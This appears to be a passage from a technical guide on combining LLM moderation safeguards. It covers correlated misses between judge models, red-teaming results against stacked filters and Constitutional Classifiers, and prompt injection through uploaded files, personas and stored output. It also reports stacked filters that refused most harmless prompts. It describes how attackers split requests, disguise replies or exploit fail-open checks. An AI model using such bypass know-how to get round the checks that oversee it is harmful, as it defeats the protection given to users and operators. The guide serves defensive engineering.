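For the two judges, p1 and p2 are both 0.105, so the product is 0.011 and the square root is 0.094. The measured rate of 0.052 exceeds the product by about 0.041, and dividing that difference by 0.094 gives a ρ of about 0.43. One judge missed 59 harmful actions, and the other caught 30 of them. It would have caught about 53 if the two judges' misses had been unrelated. The rules were less accurate than either judge but worked much better as a second filter, with a ρ close to 0.

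Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about 2.1. Even four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two.

One explanation is that similarly trained tools make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested decades ago whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also cites newer work by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have given. The paper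 also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so better judges may not make more varied errors.

Another explanation is that some inputs are hard for every tool. Suppose half of all harmful inputs are easy and each of two tools misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and each tool misses 20%. Each tool then misses 10.5% overall. Even if the tools' errors are unrelated within each half, both miss the same 2.0% of inputs, nearly twice the 1.1% you would get by multiplying 10.5% by itself. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from hard inputs ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The data were not enough to determine what caused the rest.

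Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in Yang's data. A judge from OpenAI paired with one from DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from a single company. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that language is another source of shared misses. If the input classifier can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either, and miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to what the pair will miss.

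Guard models built around different policies flag different text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three of them using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two tools always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, partly because its categories come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. Low agreement is a reason to test a pair of tools, but it doesn't show that the pair works well, because the text only one of them flags may be a false alarm.

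Yang's results also limit how far a developer can rely on rules and a judge. Their errors showed no detectable correlation but did not pass the test Yang had set for calling them independent. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, where every layer missed most cases, the errors of each pair of rules and a judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Even independent errors would not guarantee a low miss rate. On one set of actions about cloud services, which the rules did not cover well, the rules missed 52.9%.

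All of these inputs were proposed agent actions, and none came from an attacker who adjusts the attack to the safeguards in place. A chat message to a teddy bear has fewer fixed patterns for a rule to match than a command that deletes files, so the finding about overlapping judges probably carries over to chat better than the finding about rules.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

A new tool is useful only for the harmful inputs that it catches and the existing tools miss. Its accuracy on a whole test set also counts inputs that the existing tools already handle.

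Yang found that an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when added to any three judges, the improved layer caught the same leaks as the old one. Nearly all of the newly caught actions came from the cloud set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those cloud actions. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that each group of three judges had let through.

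The same tests compared adding a fourth judge with adding the original rule layer. Depending on which three judges were already in place, a fourth caught 0 to 13 more harmful actions, while the rules caught 17 to 28 more. These counts treat a request for human review as a miss.

One judge flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Which figure is better depends on whether anyone will do the reviewing. A moderation team can act on a flag, but a talking toy with no staff behind it can only give the reply or block it.

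Rankings of moderation tools, such as the comparison of 19 tools by Kang and colleagues, can therefore help a developer choose a first tool but not a second. To choose a second, the developer can run each candidate on the labelled messages that the current tool missed and count how many it catches. A tutoring company whose classifier keeps missing requests for test answers might find that a short list of the test's questions helps more than another large guard model.

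### Three questions about joint failure under attack

Yang gave every layer the same fixed inputs. With an attacker involved, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, "do these safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things:

- Can an attacker who tailors the attack to each safeguard obtain the same harmful replies past both?
- Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the whole assembled stack succeed?

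The formula for joint misses applies only to safeguards that face the same prompt. An attacker may get a harmful reply past one filter with one prompt and the same reply past a second filter with another, even though each filter would have stopped the prompt that beat the other. Showing that each filter can be beaten separately is then weak evidence that the two can be beaten together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmful requests on Vicuna and repeated the process three times. When they tailored attacks to each safeguard, the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards for pairs that did not include the guard model. When they ran the same attack twice on Vicuna with no safeguard, the correlation between the two runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Differences in how easily Vicuna complies with each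 request accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards, so the correlations alone do not show that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

On shared prompts, some correlations reached 1.0, the maximum, because two safeguards that never block anything always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the model without safeguards in any such comparison.

The results for assembled stacks are the most useful to a developer. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful reply, was 74% without safeguards and 65% with the best of the six safeguards other than the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed then counted the attempts that had succeeded against each of the six separately, which suggested that all six together would lower the rate to 47%. When they attacked the assembled six, the rate was 57%. Stacking therefore improved on the best of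 the six by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 points that the separate tests had suggested.

None of the four pairs of safeguards tested was measurably better than its stronger member alone. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack of seven safeguards, which included the guard model, and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone. That difference is too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

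### An attacker cannot cheaply find what passes them all

A joint miss rate is an average over a test set, but an attacker can search for the inputs that both filters miss. Yang's rules and judge jointly missed 7 of 560 harmful actions, and someone who discovers one of those seven can use it every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed note in their review of earlier work that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, including some whole pipelines that combine several.

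Sceptics conclude that filters give false confidence. A developer who reads "1.3%" on a test report may release a feature that would otherwise have seemed too risky, in which case the filter has made things worse. The guard model's results could easily mislead a developer in this way, because its protection depended on the type of attack. It cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3% under one family of attacks, but only from 22% to 19% under another, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

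A developer who had tested only against the first family of attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Those figures may somewhat understate how much the guard helped against the second family, because the study generally allowed more search for attacks on a safeguarded model than for attacks on the bare one. Even so, the safeguard that looked by far the strongest also varied the most in measured strength depending on the choice of attack.

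Defenders of filters reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbeatable, because it makes attacks take more effort. Based on Yang's figures, an attacker would need about 10 attempts on average to pass one judge, 19 to pass two judges, and 80 to pass the rules and a judge, if every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would need fewer. But 79 blocked messages from a single account would also give the developer a good chance to notice and suspend the account.

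Making attacks harder works less well when attackers can share what they find. If one pupil discovers wording that makes the reading tutor reveal the test answers, the rest of the class can just paste it in. The developer then has to notice the leak and fix it before the test. The added difficulty also matters less when the attacker is well funded or needs to succeed only once. The government investigators who got past four chatbots' safeguards took under 12 hours for each.

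Some evidence suggests that combining different kinds of safeguard helps against deliberate attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material. It reports that adding circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, made the filtered models robust to one class of attack, with similar performance on other tests. These were open-weight models, which attackers can download and alter, so the result supports mixing mechanisms in general more than any particular pair of moderation tools.

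Many harmful incidents involve no attacker. For example, nobody was trying to get past a filter when the Miko robot, built for a five-year-old, misheard its own name. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents they reviewed to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. However, public reports are not a random sample, and incidents in which users subverted an application tended to do disproportionate damage.

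The sceptics are right that a miss rate measured without an attacker should not decide whether to release something dangerous, but that is a much weaker reason to leave the filter out. Making cheating eight times as laborious is a real improvement for a tutoring application whose worst leak is a set of test answers. If an application could help someone cause mass casualties, though, making misuse eight times as laborious is nowhere near enough, and the developer would do better to remove the capability.

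### The added false alarms are bearable

If the developer's code blocks a message when either tool flags it, adding the second tool can raise the false-alarm rate but cannot lower it. If the tools wrongly flag shares f1 and f2 of harmless messages and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2). Even if they are not independent, the combined rate lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets out. Two tools that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages will together flag between 1% and 2% of them.

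Overlap makes the second tool less useful for catching misses, but it also limits the added false alarms. If both tools raise false alarms on the same messages, the second adds little annoyance. The table uses the earlier example of a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and tools with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It takes the ρ of 0.43 from Yang's two judges.

| Set-up | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
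|---|---|---|
| One tool | 50 | 9,990 |
| Two tools, all errors unrelated | 2 or 3 | 19,880 |
| Two tools, misses correlated at 0.43 | 23 | 19,880 |
| Two tools, misses and false alarms both correlated at 0.43 | 23 | about 15,600 |

If the two tools' errors are unrelated, adding the second tool produces about 208 extra false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. If only the misses are correlated, the figure rises to about 365. If the false alarms are equally correlated, it falls back to about 208, because the second tool then adds fewer false alarms as well as fewer catches. All of these figures are lower than the 999 false alarms per extra catch that came from lowering a single tool's threshold in the earlier example. The rates used here were invented, but a developer can make the same comparison with real ones before deciding whether to add a second tool or lower the first one's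 threshold.

Many comparisons of one tool with two are unfair because they let the pair raise more false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* gives an example with classifiers that detect changes in the kind of text an application receives. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 such changes, the best pair detected 48, and all three detected 48. The thresholds stayed the same as classifiers were added, so the larger groups could also raise more false alarms, and the paper treats their detection counts as an upper bound. A developer who can tolerate a total false-alarm rate of 1% can compare them fairly by setting each of two tools to about 0.5% and checking whether the pair still beats one tool set to 1%.

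The formula covers tools that only flag or block, but some safeguards do more. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven-layer stack 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and counted any unanswered prompt as a false refusal. The false refusal rate was 8% with Vicuna alone and 26% with the guard model alone. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore predicted a 60% rate for the full stack, but it refused 83%.

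No safeguard had refused the extra 23 prompts on its own. Two of the seven safeguards change what the model reads or how its answer is chosen, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to test for over-refusal, the stack refused 398. Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack more than tripled false refusals on the 100 paired prompts without a detectable gain in security.

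With Llama-2, none of 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Llama-2 on its own refused half of the 100 paired prompts.

These results come from a stack that nobody would use in a real product, and they don't show that two well-chosen layers would refuse too many harmless prompts. The harmless prompts tested were also much harder to judge than most of what pupils type. A developer can drop any layer that adds refusals without adding protection, as three of the seven did on Vicuna under the first family of attacks.

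False-alarm rates can change, though, when a tool is used on new material. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of the classifiers that read internal activity to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of their harmless test prompts. Yang found a large increase even on the same material. A judge recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet both times wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of data collection and 76 in another, which used different instructions and delivered the cases differently. A developer who relied on the first result would have expected false alarms on 1.6% of harmless actions but could have had 20%.

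## Where the checks sit and how their verdicts are combined

A stack's miss rate also depends on which text each tool receives and on what the developer's code does when the tools disagree. Suppose a pupil gets the reading tutor to reply "b, d, a, a". A tool needs the question as well as the reply to detect that these letters are the answers to tomorrow's test.

### Input, output or both

An input check reads the user's message before the model answers it. It can stop a bad request before the developer pays for a reply, but it has to judge the request without seeing the reply. For example, if a pupil asks a tutoring app for help with question four, the model might give a hint or the answer, and the check can't determine which from the message alone.

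An output check reads the model's reply, whatever prompted it. By then the developer has paid for the reply, and the check makes the user wait longer. It can also miss a harmful reply that makes sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in both the input and output checks of an earlier system at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces to get it past the input check, and others got the model to disguise its reply.

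Developers can filter prompts and replies with different levels of strictness. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes separate settings for each in Azure. A history tutoring app, for example, could let pupils ask about massacres but still block gory answers.

### Harm spread over several turns

Some conversations become harmful even though no single message would trigger a filter. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines these conversations by three conditions: the whole conversation breaks the policy, every turn scores below the tool's threshold when scored alone, and a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. For example, a user might collect harmless facts about a stranger, one question at a time, until the facts together reveal where she lives.

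In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much the conversation history helps. In their test, a user split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests to an AI agent. With false alarms capped at 10%, a language model caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it read only the agent's current message and 96% when it read the whole conversation so far.

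But the monitor that read everything did no better than chance at detecting indirect prompt injection. It had been prompted to judge the intent behind the tasks, and the user's intent was innocent. When Pramod and colleagues prompted it to judge the agent's latest action instead, it caught 94% of the split-up goals and over 99% of the injected instructions. So the developer should have the tool check what the model is doing as well as what the user wants. One model wrote all the test conversations, and the results don't show how the monitors would perform against a deliberate attacker.

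Reading more of the conversation can also reduce false alarms. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) flagged a conversation if their detector flagged any turn in it. Scoring each message alone missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51% of harmless ones. Scoring all the user's messages so far cut those figures to 4.2% and 22%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading more, because Qiu and Li had set the threshold using complete prompts. About half of the harmless conversations also deliberately included harmful vocabulary, so a tutor's false-alarm rate should be lower than either 51% or 22%.

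Guard models differ in how well they detect attacks from a full transcript. Mishra and colleagues gave two small guard models whole conversations, some containing attacks written by people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped the models tell them apart. A developer should repeat the comparison on the application's own conversations.

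Instructions in the prompt also protect less well over several turns. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's screen. When each request stood alone, a protective prompt cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, measured per test case, from 40.1% to 14.5%. With the protective prompt still in place, spreading the attack over four turns raised the rate by about 20 percentage points on all three models tested.

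The drawback of reading the whole conversation is the extra processing. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a tool that reads every turn once processes 4,000 tokens over 20 turns, while one that rereads the conversation after every turn processes 42,000. Caching, which stores the results of earlier reading, avoids much of this work where the service supports it. Otherwise, a developer can run a lighter check on each turn and the full check every few turns. The panda toy needed at least these periodic full checks, because its safeguards began to weaken after half an hour.

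### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Many applications stream replies, showing the text as the model produces it. An output check then has to work on unfinished text. The developer can hold back each piece until the check clears it, or show it immediately and cut the reply off if the check later flags it.

Bedrock Guardrails can either hold text back until it has been checked or show it while the check runs, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default is to hold text back, which adds delay but, AWS says, is more accurate. Azure also holds text back by default. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* reports that some developers found this slow and jerky and switched to the other mode, which means their users can read harmful text before the filter reacts.

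Checking a reply in smaller pieces allows quicker rejection but requires more calls to the filter, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a tool that connects applications to Bedrock's filter. With a check every 50 characters, the default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a reply of 1,000 characters needs about 20 calls. If each call rereads the reply from the start, the tool processes some text many times. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) set out to avoid this repetition with a monitor that takes in one new token at a time.

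Checking sentence by sentence is a reasonable compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that most of the checking time adds no delay because the checks run while the model writes the next sentence. Stopping unsafe replies early also saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply, depending on the test set. For a talking toy, the developer should delay speech by at least a sentence, because the toy can't take back what it has said.

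### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose the reading tutor runs three tools on each reply: a general harm classifier, a guard model given the tutor's policy, and a check against a list of test answers. The table shows three rules applied to their verdicts.

| Reply | Harm classifier | Guard model | Answer list | Block if any flags | Block if most flag | Pass disagreements on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
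| A summary of chapter two | Pass | Pass | Pass | Show | Show | Show |
| The answer to question four | Pass | Pass | Flag | Block | Show | Stronger check |
| An account of a battle | Flag | Pass | Pass | Block | Show | Stronger check |
| An insult aimed at the pupil | Flag | Flag | Pass | Block | Block | Stronger check |

Majority voting handles the battle well but releases the test answer, because only one of the tools could recognise it. Voting suits tools that do the same job. When tools look for different things, the code should block the content if any of them flags it, because the only tool able to detect a problem would otherwise be outvoted.

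When several tools do the same job, the rule for combining their verdicts trades misses against false alarms. Suppose three tools, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, check the earlier million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. If the tools' errors are independent, blocking every message that any tool flags misses almost no harmful messages but blocks about 29,700 harmless ones. Blocking only messages that at least two tools flag misses about 7 harmful messages and blocks about 300 harmless ones, both fewer than with a single tool. Real tools tend to miss the same messages, so the gain will be smaller.

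Escalating every disagreement would send about 29,800 of those messages to the stronger check. A person would need nearly 500 hours to review them at a minute each, so most developers would need to use a stronger model for the bulk of them and have people review only the cases that are hard for the model.

Code can also average the tools' scores, provided it first adjusts for their different thresholds. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) shift each small classifier's score so that its threshold falls at 0.5, then average the scores. On datasets that none of the classifiers had trained on, each was weak individually, and the combined classifier still missed 34.2% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 30.7% of safe ones.

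### Parallel, sequence and cascade

When checks run in sequence, their delays add up. If the input check takes 0.2 seconds, the model 2 seconds and the output check 0.3 seconds, the user waits 2.5 seconds. Running the input check in parallel with the model cuts the wait to 2.3 seconds. Writer, whose platform offers both arrangements, points out that a parallel check adds almost no delay unless it takes longer than the model.

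When a moderation check runs in parallel with the model, the developer may pay for replies that nobody sees, according to OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API*. That waste is small if the tool flags about 1% of messages. But a parallel check is a bad idea when the model can act, because an agent could send an email before the check finishes.

In an ordinary sequence, a message that passes one check goes on to the next, and any check can block it. In a cascade, the first check uses little compute, and only the messages it flags go on to a second check, which uses more compute and determines whether to block them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to image recognition in 2001, when researchers used a test that needed little computation to discard most of a picture before examining the rest.

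If the first check costs c1 per message, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then:

average cost per message = c1 + e·c2

If the first check costs a third as much as the second and sends it 10% of traffic, the average cost is 43% of running the second check on everything. The first check accounts for about 77% of that, so further savings have to come mainly from making the first check cheaper.

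A cascade can catch only what its first check flags. If the first check flags 98% of harmful messages and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. The developer should therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there, since each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two versions of a system that combines these ideas. The system guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain.

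Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example questions and replies from it. They reworded and translated the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results, either of which can block an exchange. One checks the input. The other scores the reply after every token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold.

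Sharma and colleagues then paid outsiders to red-team a prototype, that is, to look for ways to break it. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, none of the 183 active participants found one jailbreak that got all ten forbidden questions answered. In a sample of their prompts, about 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

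An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It required 23.7% more computation and refused about 19 more of the 5,000 conversations tested, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

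In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues built the second version in three steps. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. They then formed a cascade by putting a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. Finally, they replaced that front classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the activity inside Claude as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already done most of it.

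The table gives their results. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered at least half as fully as an unguarded model would answer them.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
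| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The code then combined their scores in a weighted sum, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

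The evidence for a large cost saving is convincing, though part of the saving came from newer, cheaper models. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence that the probe made the system stronger. Even at the oldest system's rate, the expected number is only 3.7, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about one in nine.

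Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. Paid participants had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers working outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak for the final system is probably hard to find, but the tests can't show that none exists.

### What a developer can copy

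Probes read a model's internal activity, so developers can use them on an open-weight model they run themselves but not on Claude or GPT through an API. The rest of the design doesn't need that access. The two-stage cascade had no probe, and it used less than a fifth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, with a similar vulnerability rate. Developers can also write lists of permitted and forbidden content, generate training examples from them, and set thresholds on ordinary conversations.

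The saving depends on how well the first check sorts the traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) put a small classifier in front of a guard model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one setting, the classifier sent 43% of prompts and 35% of replies to the guard model, far more than Anthropic's probe passed on. Sending more to the guard model improved accuracy but reduced the saving.

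*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports better savings from classifiers that run on ordinary processors. They handled 80–95% of familiar traffic and cut costs by up to a factor of five. But they failed silently on unfamiliar inputs, and a message that the first check confidently passes never reaches the second. A developer can look for such misses by sending a random 1% of passed messages to the second check.

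Anthropic's classifiers also covered a narrow subject. Questions about nerve agents are rare in ordinary traffic and fairly distinctive. A tutoring application that screens for cheating, bullying and unsuitable stories will probably have more borderline cases and a higher refusal rate.

### When the moderation service doesn't answer

A moderation tool that runs on someone else's servers will sometimes time out. The developer's code can then show the reply unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). The sample code in OpenAI's guide sets no time limit of its own, so a stalled check holds up the reply.

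If one call to the check in 1,000 fails at random, failing open leaves 1,000 of a million messages unchecked, and about one of those will be harmful. Failing closed withholds 1,000 replies, a small addition to the 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example. Neither does much damage. Long outages and failures that a user can cause are worse. If very long messages make the check time out, attackers can bypass a check that fails open by sending such messages.

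Applications for children, and any that could do serious harm, should therefore fail closed. The code can retry once, then use a small tool on the developer's own server, and show a stock sentence if that also fails. A tool that only adds a helpline number can fail open. In either case, the code should record a missing verdict as missing, because code that treats an error as "not flagged" fails open even if nobody decided that it should.

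### What a refusal should reveal

OpenAI's sample code shows one message when the input check fires and a different one when the output check does. The example in agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails*, a guide to software that sits between applications and models, also uses separate rejection messages for its pattern matcher and its moderation tool. Separate messages help a developer find faults, but an attacker can also learn from them which check to work on next. Anthropic said that detailed feedback from its automatic grader had made attacks on its public demonstration easier, and a refusal that reveals which check fired gives attackers some of the same help.

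It is safer to use one refusal message for all checks and keep the tool, score and category in a private log. Response time can still hint at whether an input or output check refused, since input checks usually refuse sooner. Hiding this difference would mean delaying every refusal, which is rarely worthwhile for a tutor.

Someone who pastes in a card number by mistake should be told that the message contained one, and a pupil who mentions self-harm should get help. For everything else, the tutor can say that it can't help with that and suggest going back to the story.

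### Stopping other code from skipping the checks

Checks protect only the calls that pass through them. A developer might guard the tutor's chat window, then add a nightly script that writes progress reports by calling the model directly. The simplest remedy is to send every call through a gateway, a program that runs the checks and forwards the request to the provider. In agentgateway's example, the gateway holds the provider's key. If no other program has a working key, every call has to go through the gateway, so the developer should also cancel any older keys. Comparing the provider's bill with the gateway's log can reveal calls that bypassed it.

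A gateway's settings also need checking. Cloudflare's Guardrails, described in *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*, lets developers moderate prompts, replies or both, and choose between flagging and blocking. A gateway set only to flag would let harmful replies through. Kong's tool checks only inputs by default. In agentgateway's example, OpenAI's moderation covers requests but not replies, so a developer who copied it would have no harm check on the output unless the custom check supplied one.

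The code that acts on a verdict can fail too. During the first test of Anthropic's system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the reply. A developer can test for this by feeding the finished application a harmless phrase that the tool is set to block and confirming that no text after it reaches the screen.

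## Text written by users and other outsiders

A gateway can run the same checks on every call, but a single call from the reading tutor may combine the developer's instructions, a pupil's question and a web page about foxes. The trust boundary separates text the developer wrote or checked from untrusted text, most of which is harmless.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes attacks by the user from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party. The table shows how the trust boundary applies to five common kinds of text.

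| Text | Who could attack | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message | The user, or the author of something the user pasted in | The company, other customers or the user |
| A product review that the model summarises | Anyone who can post a review | Shoppers and competing sellers |
| An uploaded file | The person who uploads it, or its original author | Whoever relies on the model's reading of it |
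| A persona that one user writes for others | The persona's author | The people who talk to it |
| Model output that the application stores and reads again | Anyone whose text influenced that output | Whoever relies on the later reply |

A malicious prompt entered by a user may be the user's own attack or someone else's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot. A customer might get the chatbot to insult the shop, then publish a screenshot. If the developer built the chatbot badly, the customer might also get it to return somebody else's order. An outside attacker might trick a customer into entering a prompt that leaks the customer's own data.

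Uploaded files have the same ambiguity. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank it first, which harms the employer and the other applicants. A pupil who uploads a worksheet from the internet may not know what it contains. The developer therefore can't rely on who uploaded a file to decide whether to trust it.

Personas don't fit neatly into either of Anthropic's situations, because one user can attack another. On the chatbot platform Character.AI, users write character descriptions that work as prompts for the platform's model, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). The platform has more than 10 million of these characters, and young people are among those who talk to them, so a stranger can write part of the instructions for their conversations.

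Stored model output is the easiest case to overlook, because the developer's own application produced it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, gets an answer from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message before the last step isn't enough, because the summary may repeat instructions from it, so the stricter design deletes the summary too. The reading tutor has a similar weakness if a pupil can get it to record that he has finished chapter nine and a script later copies that record into a report for his teacher.

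### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A badly built website creates each query by joining its own commands to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types SQL into the form can make the database run it, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can store the text or search for it but never runs it.

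David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models don't separate instructions from data. A model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from everything before it. Labels that distinguish the developer's text from a user's are part of the same sequence. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer, but it can't guarantee that the model will never treat an outsider's text as an instruction. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

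He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers have to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

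The content of a text often isn't enough to determine whether a model should follow an instruction in it. Much legitimate business email contains instructions, such as "please send me the invoice by Friday." Whether the model should act on that request depends on who sent the email, whom it addresses and what the user asked for.

Models with access to customer accounts need limits on what they can do, even if they become harder to manipulate than people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares them to human support staff, who have similar access and can also be tricked. Companies cap the refunds that staff can issue because they expect some customers to mislead them, and OpenAI recommends similar limits for models. OpenAI also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, which may turn out to be true. But an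 attacker who fools one model can reuse the same text wherever that model runs, whereas a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next.

### Placing and marking untrusted text

The simplest measure is to keep untrusted text out of the system prompt. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* explains that developer messages take precedence over user messages, so outsiders gain the most control when their text is placed in a developer message. For example, a developer makes this mistake by inserting a pupil's chosen nickname into a tutoring application's system prompt if the nickname can be a paragraph long.

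OpenAI advises developers to pass untrusted input in user messages. Anthropic wants third-party content to go only in tool results, the messages in which an application returns output from a search or other tool. It trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. In the reading tutor, the pupil's question would go in a user message and the fox page in a tool result.

However, a model that is less likely to follow instructions in tool results might still accept false claims in them. Tool results are often a model's best source of information, so a false claim about a toaster might be more persuasive there than in a user's message. A developer should test the placement with the chosen model, and again after changing models.

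Personas are harder to place in a prompt because the model is supposed to follow them. If a persona is in a tool result, Claude might ignore it or treat it as an attack. A platform can put its own rules in the system prompt and the persona below them, which makes the model more likely to obey the rules when the two conflict but doesn't guarantee it.

Marking means telling the model which text is untrusted and where it begins and ends. Anthropic recommends naming the source, such as an email from an unknown sender, and encoding the text as JSON, a standard format that stores data in named fields. If a review contains a quotation mark, the encoding puts a backslash before it to show that it is part of the review. The review's author then can't use a quotation mark to end the field early and make the rest look like the developer's text.

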